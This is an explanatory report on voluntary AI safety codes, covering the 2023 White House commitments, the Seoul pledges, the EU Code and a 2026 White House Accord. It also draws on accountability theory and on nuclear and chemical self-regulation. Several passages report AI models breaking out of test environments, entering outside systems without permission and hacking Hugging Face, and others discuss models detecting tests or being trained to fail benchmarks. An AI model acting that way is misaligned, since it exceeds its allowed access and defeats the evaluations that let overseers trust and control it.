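# Voluntary AI safety codes: company discretion, outside scrutiny and accountability

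## What voluntary AI safety codes are and what accountability requires

A voluntary AI safety code is a published set of commitments to look for and limit dangers in advanced AI models. Developers of these models choose whether to sign. Those that do usually promise to test a new model before release for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, to guard the model against theft, and to publish some account of the test results. The main codes date from 2023 onwards, and most carry no penalty for breaking them. They also leave a good deal to the developer's discretion, including which risks are acceptable and which tests are adequate. The debate over voluntary codes is mostly about whether anyone can hold a company to account when it has so much discretion.

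### Three kinds of code

The simplest kind is a safety framework, in which a single developer sets out how it will assess and limit the risks of its own models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve relied on capability thresholds, or risk tiers, which are levels of ability or risk at which the developer is supposed to tighten its security and its controls on misuse. Anthropic's framework at that time, for example, had a tier for any model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a developer cannot tighten its safeguards,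 most frameworks provide for a halt. METR found conditions for stopping a release in nine frameworks and for stopping development in eight. All twelve also had provisions for revising the framework.

In a pledge to a government, several companies make the same promises at the same time, usually at a summit or ceremony, and a government announces them. The text tends to be short and general because many firms have to agree to it. The government can point to the pledge later, but it gains no new power to punish a company that breaks it.

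The remaining kind is a code tied to a law. In this approach, known as co-regulation, the law sets the duty, and officials work with industry and others to write a code that describes one way of meeting it. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), which developers may use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

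In practice the three kinds overlap. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies pledged to governments that they would publish safety frameworks. California has since gone further with Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The same document can therefore be voluntary in one place and required by law in another, even where the company still decides most of what goes into it.

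### The main codes since 2023

In July 2023 seven American companies agreed at the White House to eight commitments, ranging from testing by outside experts to research on climate change and cancer. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which set out the commitments, described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same ground. Eight more companies signed in September, when the administration was already preparing an executive order on AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as a bridge to government action.

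The American government had also promised to work with allies on an international code. In October 2023 the G7 group of large industrial democracies issued a voluntary one, the Hiroshima code of conduct, for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

In May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul summit. The signatories included Chinese and Emirati firms and the leading American ones, and four more companies joined later. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below the limits they had set. The 2023 White House commitments had included no such promise.

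The EU Code followed on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Since August 2026, the Commission has had powers to enforce the underlying law, including by demanding information and recalling models.

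On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, outside checks and board oversight, and that the agreement created no new regulatory requirements. The Accord does leave room for later laws, though. The previous administration had also obtained voluntary commitments, which it described three years earlier as a bridge to binding federal rules.

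### What it means to hold a developer to account

Nearly all of these documents promise some form of accountability, but the word can cover almost anything. The standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens thought the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and wanted to keep it for one relation, between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that has done something, and the forum is the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the explanation and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

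Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, or at most require a judgement as well. Bovens insisted on consequences because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. The sanction need not be used, and it can be a fine, bad publicity or a forced resignation. It can also come from someone other than the forum. Audit offices, for example, can expose waste but cannot stop it, so they rely on a parliament to apply pressure.

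On this definition, publishing a safety report is not enough for accountability. The report gives a forum information to examine, but a report addressed to the general public does not oblige the company to answer anyone's questions about it. Consulting outsiders while drafting a policy is not enough either, because accountability concerns what the company has already done.

Bovens was writing about public bodies, whereas AI companies have unelected managers and may lawfully keep many secrets. His definition still applies, because it describes a relation that does not depend on who the actor is. It also allows for voluntary arrangements, since an actor can impose the duty to explain on itself, for instance by commissioning an audit. Bovens called the voluntary form horizontal accountability, in contrast to the vertical form, in which the forum has formal power over the actor. But he doubted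 whether many horizontal arrangements counted as accountability, because the forum often cannot judge or sanction the actor.

For example, one of the three headings in the Seoul commitments is that organisations "are accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. Under that heading, the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) only commits companies to adhere to their commitments, develop and review internal governance frameworks, and assign roles and resources. These measures may be good management, but the only accountability they create, in Bovens's sense, is that of employees to their employer.

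Bovens's four parts can be turned into four questions to put to any code:

- Is the promise specific enough that a developer could clearly break it?
- Can someone outside the company see whether the developer kept it?
- Who judges?
- What follows a breach?

The question about specificity comes first because a forum needs a standard to judge by. Bovens considered legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts work from detailed rules. The 2023 White House commitments contain both specific and vague wording. The companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within the scope of the commitments, and an outsider can check whether a report exists. They also promised to "give significant attention" to biological and cyber risks when designing their tests, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had given too little.

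The most serious Seoul commitment is not to build or release a model whose risks cannot be kept within limits. Each company sets those limits itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. It also decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. Companies commit to telling the public how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text sets no consequence for a breach, so any consequence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the press, customers, investors or a legislature.

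### What discretion buys and what scrutiny costs

There are reasonable grounds for leaving companies this discretion. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model is dangerous, and a test that is adequate one year may be useless the next. A developer with discretion can drop a bad test, add a risk that no one had foreseen, or tighten a safeguard without waiting for twenty signatories to agree. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach because of the "evolving state of the science", provided they publish and explain the change. In the passage of its framework that METR reproduces, Microsoft defends verbal thresholds over numerical ones on similar grounds, because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still immature.

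Leaving a code's terms to the company's judgment makes a breach harder to prove. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly help" a novice make a weapon, and then releases a model that gives novices some help. An outsider who objects has to show that the help was significant, but the company wrote the term, ran the test and interpreted the result. The company may be right that the help was not significant, but a careless company could give the same answer as an honest one.

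Outside scrutiny makes that difference easier to see, but it takes time and money and can expose sensitive information. Testers need days or weeks with a model before release, while competitors are releasing theirs. They may also need to see unreleased systems and internal records that are valuable to rivals. A detailed public finding about how a model helps with a weapon could help someone build one. If the developer pays for the testing, the tester has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Bovens warned that too much checking can turn government agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies that learn less from their mistakes. Staff at an AI company could likewise end up perfecting paperwork for outdated risks.

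A code can combine discretion with scrutiny by letting a developer choose its own tests but requiring it to disclose and justify the choice to a reviewer with the authority to reject it. How effective that scrutiny is depends largely on who the reviewer is and what they are allowed to examine.

### Evaluators and auditors

Outside scrutiny comes from external evaluators, who test models, and external auditors, who check companies. An evaluator might try to get a model to plan a cyberattack or persuade it to bypass its safeguards, and then reports what the model did. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, whether the right people saw the results, and whether the safeguards were in place by the date the developer's framework required.

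An evaluator assesses whether a model is safe, while an auditor assesses whether its developer kept its commitments, and their answers can differ. A harmless model may pass every evaluation even though its developer skipped half the checks it had committed to. A developer may also follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model because it set its risk tiers too high.

The Seoul commitments distinguish the two roles fairly well. Companies must explain "how, if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models and, separately, in assessing whether the framework is adequate and whether the company adheres to it. A company could therefore comply by saying that no outsiders are involved. The Accord does not separate the roles. As Mascellino describes it, signatories are to have an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assess whether their controls are working,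 and a company could arguably satisfy that with model tests alone. Neither evaluators nor auditors can normally impose penalties. Their influence depends on who receives their findings, which under the Accord is a committee of the company's own board.

Reactions to the Accord were fairly typical of opinion about voluntary codes. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory, told reporters the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Three main views of such codes underlie these reactions. The first is that developers should keep control of most decisions, because they know their models best and the science changes faster than rules can. The second is that companies will break promises that carry no penalty once keeping them would mean losing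 money or their lead over competitors. The third is that a code can hold developers to account if it is backed by law and a regulator can reject their answers.

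## The case for trusting companies' own judgement

Defenders of voluntary codes think that AI developers are better placed than anyone else to work out what safe practice is, and that if a government writes its current guesses into law, it will have trouble removing them later. They can hold both views without believing that AI companies are unusually virtuous.

### Why fixed rules may be premature

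A fixed safety rule needs something to measure and a limit to set on it. Engineers know what pressure a boiler must withstand and how to test it, but researchers have not agreed on what to measure in AI models or what limits to set. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, one team might give it exam questions, while another might watch novices attempt laboratory work with its help. A high score on the exam does not show how well the novices will do.

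New risks can also appear with little warning. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gave the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from its prompt. Early language models could not do this, and he recalled that the unpredicted change gave attackers more to exploit. A rulebook written a year earlier would not have covered it.

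In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a way of regulating under this kind of uncertainty. Under management-based regulation, a regulator requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan, rather than telling it which equipment to use or setting a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suited industries in which firms differ too much for one rule to fit them all and regulators cannot easily measure the result. In food safety, one of their examples, a meat plant has to find the points in its process where contamination could occur and put controls there. An AI developer's safety framework works in much the same way.

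Jonas Schuett and colleagues applied similar reasoning to advanced AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A broad principle, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, lasts longer and suits a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour to require. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

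### What developers know

A developer knows what data went into a model, can test it at every stage of training and can watch how people use it after release. An outside tester may get a few weeks with a nearly finished product. President Trump made this argument bluntly after the signing of the Accord, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

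Industry had made the argument in more detail while experts were drafting the EU Code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a proposed requirement that developers submit capability forecasts and risk plans four weeks after notifying the authorities of a model. It argued that training would usually still be under way, so officials would receive a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture". The submission also opposed requiring qualifications such as a PhD for a company's own evaluators, because in a large company researchers may devise a test that security engineers then run.

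The submission's main request on testing was that the EU Code encourage outside assessment but not require it. It argued that the science of evaluation was young, that there were few qualified assessors, and that nobody had settled how to tell whether an outside test was valid. It proposed encouraging an external assessment before release if the model posed risks beyond those of existing models, the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and the developer could find a qualified assessor. More flexible arrangements could include outside contributions to internal tests and bug bounties, which are rewards for people who find flaws.

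The shortage of assessors was a fair point, but all three conditions had to hold, and a leading AI company will rarely conclude that it lacks expertise in its own models. The shortage may also last longer if nobody has to hire an assessor. A developer's superior knowledge is a good reason to let it design tests, but a much weaker reason to let it decide alone whether the results are good enough, because outsiders cannot easily tell when a better-informed company is wrong.

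### Aiming at the test

Suppose a law banned the release of any model that scored above 60 per cent on a published set of virology questions. A developer could train its model to get those questions wrong while leaving most of its knowledge of virology intact. The model would then be almost as dangerous as before, despite its lower score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to manipulate it.

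Defenders of discretion conclude that developers must be free to replace leaked questions and add harder tasks when a model masters the old ones. Developers may also need new methods for models that recognise when someone is testing them, an ability that Campos warned could drastically reduce the value of evaluations.

However, a company can also game a test it wrote itself, and outsiders may be less likely to notice. Campos preferred the structure of the EU Code, in which detailed measures serve a broader commitment to keep risks acceptable. Companies have considerable freedom in how they meet that commitment, but they must still meet it even if they pass an individual measure. The risk of gaming is therefore a good reason to avoid rigid tests, but it does not show that a code should be voluntary.

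### Speed

The clearest advantage of voluntary codes is speed. In early August 2026, Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting that a model had reached beyond its test environment. Six companies signed the Accord less than eight weeks later. By comparison, the EU Code took ten months, four drafts and more than ten workshops with developers, by Campos's account, and the law behind it took years.

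Legislative proposals can also become outdated before legislators vote on them. After the Accord's signing, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, said an earlier House AI task force's proposals had been "rendered obsolete". Duball reports that Johnson blamed both technological progress and the difficulty of reaching consensus. If Congress had enacted the proposals, companies might now be complying with obsolete law.

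But a quick agreement can leave most of the work for later. The Accord had no dates when the companies signed it, and the first deadlines fall three months after the ceremony. It also came together quickly only because it was short enough for six competitors to accept.

The four arguments make a good case for letting developers choose their methods. They make a weaker case for freeing developers from supervision, which the scholars who favour flexibility do not advocate. Coglianese and Lazer wrote about planning that the state requires and can inspect, because a firm's interests only partly match the public's. Schuett and colleagues wanted the principles to be mandatory, with regulators watching closely and governments urgently building their own expertise. A defender of purely voluntary codes must also argue that companies will use their freedom well without compulsion, or at least well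 enough until a law is ready.

### The Accord as self-regulation

The Accord is the clearest recent example of this view in practice. Its two names have caused some confusion. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text. The White House calls it "the Accord", and most of the press calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump posted the short text, with a page of signatures, on his social media platform, Truth Social.

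Trump signed it himself. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic, while OpenAI's signature came from its president, Greg Brockman. Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
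- **An internal team.** The company gives a team the authority to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **External audits.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- **Review by a board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

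The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The text does not specify any test, risk tier or limit on what a model may do. Each company writes its own controls, and its directors judge the results. This is close to the planning approach that Coglianese and Lazer described, except that no regulator reads the plan.

This appealed to some supporters. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. According to Basu, David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed a path towards self-regulation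 and called the framework a positive step in many ways, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg was more modest and, like Amodei, called it "a start".

Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". Nobody announced a way of enforcing it, and critics doubt that companies under commercial pressure will keep a promise that carries no penalty for breaking it. When Trump spoke of catching people who used the models for harm, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that can act against companies for deceptive claims.

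The phrase "morally binding" has some meaning. The heads of these companies signed a public text, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later. The text also leaves room for later laws, so companies that neglect the four steps may give legislators a reason to act. But the promise has no deadline, so it is hard to embarrass a company for not keeping it.

The White House published the dates on X on the evening of 3 December 2026, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The White House's list included SpaceX, the parent company of xAI.

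| Part of the Accord | What the companies agreed in December | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External audits | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
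| Review by a board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the Accord easier to check. A company that has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day will have missed a clear deadline. The commitment to a board meeting is weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to hold it, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

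*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the target date for the board meeting, and the minimum standards need not exist until that same day. A committee could therefore hold its first compliance review on time without any audit findings.

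### How nuclear operators policed themselves

The best historical case for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, a similar sequence at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had ended without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1979 the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and circulate lessons from accidents and near-accidents. Every company that ran a nuclear power plant in the United States joined.

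The political scientist Joseph Rees told its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to executives' belief, after Three Mile Island, that one more serious accident at anyone's plant could end nuclear power in the United States. Even a careful company therefore had a strong reason to worry about safety at other companies. Federal law added a financial reason. Since 1975, it has required all plant operators to help pay the damages from a sufficiently costly accident at any one plant.

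INPO's inspection teams included staff on loan from other power companies, who knew the work. A team spent about two weeks at a plant, roughly every two years, and compared what it saw with broad performance objectives. Each plant received a rating. INPO kept its reports from the public, but its president showed the ratings to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting. An executive with a poor rating faced peers who knew about it and whose own businesses were threatened by the plant's poor performance.

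A poor rating could cost a power company money as well as embarrass it. The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required its members to belong to INPO and considered the ratings when setting premiums.

INPO's peer pressure worked on most companies, but it needed the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that could fine an operator or close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure succeeded only after the commission had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the owner had not done enough about it. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

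The industry's record improved a great deal. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output around 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. The country has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after that accident. Peer inspection did not catch everything, either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

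### Which of INPO's conditions AI developers meet

AI developers depend on each other's conduct to some extent, because a disaster caused by one company could lead to strict laws for all of them. When models from three companies reached systems they should not have, the whole industry came under suspicion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

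But the power companies of 1979 were mostly regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. AI companies do compete, so they may benefit from a rival's smaller problems, and they have more information to keep from one another. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill raised the same difficulty in 2011, when it considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. INPO also covered every American operator, whereas the Accord has only six signatories, and neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer is among them.

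The Accord does not provide for peer inspection. The companies will meet to discuss standards, but each hires its own auditor, whose independence is open to question, and the findings go to its own board. The chief executives of rival companies will not see a rating. An exchange of staff like INPO's would be awkward because a visiting engineer could learn trade secrets worth billions of dollars.

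Sharing lessons from near-accidents should be easier, and there has been some progress. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, according to Mascellino, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that in October the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But an industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the EU to drop mandatory reporting of near-misses because their scope was unclear and companies had limited resources to deal with real incidents. INPO's members had learned from Three Mile Island how serious the consequences of ignoring a near-miss could be.

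AI developers also have no mutual insurer that makes membership of a safety body a condition of cover. They face lawsuits, which could eventually create similar pressure. OpenAI is defending a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball notes that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An insurer covering that risk could charge higher premiums to companies with poor controls, but it would need a way to compare developers' controls, which the Accord does not yet provide.

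No American statute authorizes a federal agency to license AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, but it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The companies do answer to other regulators, including the European Commission and the state of California, but neither is a party to the Accord.

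Some of the pressure for a stronger regulator now comes from within the industry. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft would also keep companies' own evaluations and independent assessment, and have governments build on practices the industry has already developed. Its proposal leaves developers a good deal of discretion, but is closer than the Accord to the arrangement under which INPO succeeded.

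## The case that promises without penalties fail

Most critics of voluntary codes accept that developers know their models best, but object that a company can know what safe practice requires and still have good business reasons to avoid it. They conclude that only binding rules, or liability for the harm a model causes, will hold developers to account.

### Why a company might sign and do little

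Testing a model properly for safety and fixing the problems found can delay a release by weeks or months, and a rival that skips this work can use that time to win customers. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives called for faster testing, and that the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. According to the same report, the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face.

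Customers and the public usually cannot tell which companies have done the safety work. The summer's incidents happened during research and testing, before any outsider had access to the models (MacCarthy and Beier, *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, 2026). Even a developer may not notice an incident when it happens. Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside systems only when it reviewed old test runs after the Hugging Face breach (Slabe, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, 2026). When the public does learn of a failure, the consequences often fall on the whole industry and not only on the careless company (Lenox, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, 2004).

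A company in this position does best by signing the code, which earns it some goodwill, and then doing as little as possible. Suppose companies A and B have both signed and are each about to release a model. Each can do the promised safety work or skimp on it. The invented figures below show each company's profit from its model in millions of dollars.

| | B does the work | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
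| **A does the work** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 40, B earns 120 |
| **A skimps** | A earns 120, B earns 40 | A earns 80, B earns 80 |

If only A skimps on safety work, it releases first and takes customers from B. If both skimp, neither gets a lead, and both lose some business because of accidents and public distrust. Each would earn more if both did the work than if both skimped, but A earns more by skimping whatever B does: 120 instead of 100 if B does the work, and 80 instead of 40 if B skimps. B faces the same choice, so both skimp. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

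A penalty changes A's choice if the expected penalty, which is its size multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds A's gain from skimping. That gain is $20 million if B does the work and $40 million if B skimps. An expected penalty above $40 million therefore makes the work worthwhile in either case, while one between $20 million and $40 million does so only if A expects B to do the work too. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $400 million to work in either case, which is four times what A would earn on the model if both companies kept their promises. If auditors raise the chance to one in two, anything over $80 million is enough.

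A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, gives some idea of what a real penalty might look like. It would require developers to register their most advanced models and to give the National Security Agency the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at least 21 days before release. The minimum fine is $100,000 for each day that a model stays available in breach, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That comes to $36.5 million over a year. In the invented example, even if detection were certain, a fine of that size would deter A only if A trusted B. A leading model can also earn far more than $100 million. Detection should at least be easy, because anyone could check whether a model was on the public registry that the bill would create.

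The table covers only one release, but real companies compete over many. If B could see that A had skimped, it could skimp on its own next model. A would then earn 80 on each later release instead of 100, and these losses would soon outweigh its single gain of 20. Small groups of companies can therefore keep an agreement without formal penalties if they can see what the others are doing. Safety work may also pay for itself if customers want reliable models, but companies would then have a reason to do it without a code.

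### The chemical industry's experiment

The best-known test of this argument comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to adopt it.

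Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association did not require an outside check, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

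*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with chemical companies that had not joined. It used data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report emissions of listed chemicals. The study covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

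King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But members improved no faster after 1990 than they had before, while the rest of the industry sped up. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to companies that had not joined.

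King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly, but the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when they removed fixed differences between companies. That analysis depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care had made its members worse, and more confident that it had not made them better. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. The study did not measure accidents or injuries to workers, where the programme might have done more good.

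Companies also choose whether to join, and if those that find pollution hardest to reduce are the keenest to do so, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later working paper, dealt with this by using the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, for instance, might lead the company to join, but should not directly affect pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership did not, on average, reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. The programme seemed to reduce pollution at a small group of plants, but pollution rose at a much larger group.

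### What outside certification changed

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which addressed one of the main complaints about the programme. Two studies covering 1996 to 2010 found little sign that it helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

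These results do not prove that certification was useless, because serious accidents are rare and a modest improvement would be hard to detect. But the payoff example suggests why certification might achieve little, since a higher chance of detection matters only if companies that fail face consequences. The effect also depends on what the certifier checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. A certifier can confirm that a plant has such a system without checking whether the plant pollutes less. Auditors under the Accord could have the same problem, because each company writes its own controls.

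The association, now the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. Members have cut their hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017, according to the council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The figures cover only members, so they cannot show whether companies outside the programme did just as well.

Researchers would struggle to run a similar study of AI codes. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because federal law required both to report their emissions. No equivalent public register covers the safety of AI models. Supporters and critics of the Accord may therefore both find it hard to show whether it works.

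### Punishment without a statute

Defenders of voluntary codes reply that companies can suffer for breaking a promise without any new law. Customers can leave, staff can resign or speak out, insurers can raise premiums, and investors can sell shares. In the invented example, the certain loss of a $50 million contract would deter skimping as well as a fine of the same size. King and Lenox also took seriously the idea that peers can shame a company into improving, as nuclear executives did, and that members can learn better methods from one another.

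In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risks from their companies' products. Within about a week, members of Congress had started several new bipartisan efforts to regulate AI, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). This supports the defenders' view that staff can put pressure on a company, although in this case the pressure was the prospect of a law.

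The pressure that insurers and investors put on developers also depends partly on the law, because much of a company's financial risk comes from lawsuits. If courts could not make developers pay for the harm their models cause, an insurer would have less reason to charge a careless developer more.

A shared code can even protect a company's reputation. Reputation works best when people can compare companies' conduct, and a list of signatories does not help them do that. King and Lenox described a "smoke screen" effect, in which outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones once all have adopted the same standard. After an accident, a company can also cite its membership as evidence that it was careful.

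### Calls for liability and mandatory review

Several critics of the Accord want governments or courts to impose penalties. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the Accord let developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm from AI. He complained, in remarks quoted by Duball, that developers make unsafe decisions and the American people bear the consequences.

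Under liability law, a victim who knows about the harm can sue even if no regulator has discovered that the company skimped on its tests, though the victim may still have to prove that the company was at fault. This suits visible accidents such as the Hugging Face hack. Liability is less useful when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or when the damage is more than the company can pay for. Slabe proposed going further with a new criminal offence for companies whose AI agents cause preventable harm.

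A mandatory review would try to catch the danger before release. In September 2026 senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender quotes. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers whose systems exceeded a computing-power threshold would have to take part before putting their models on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

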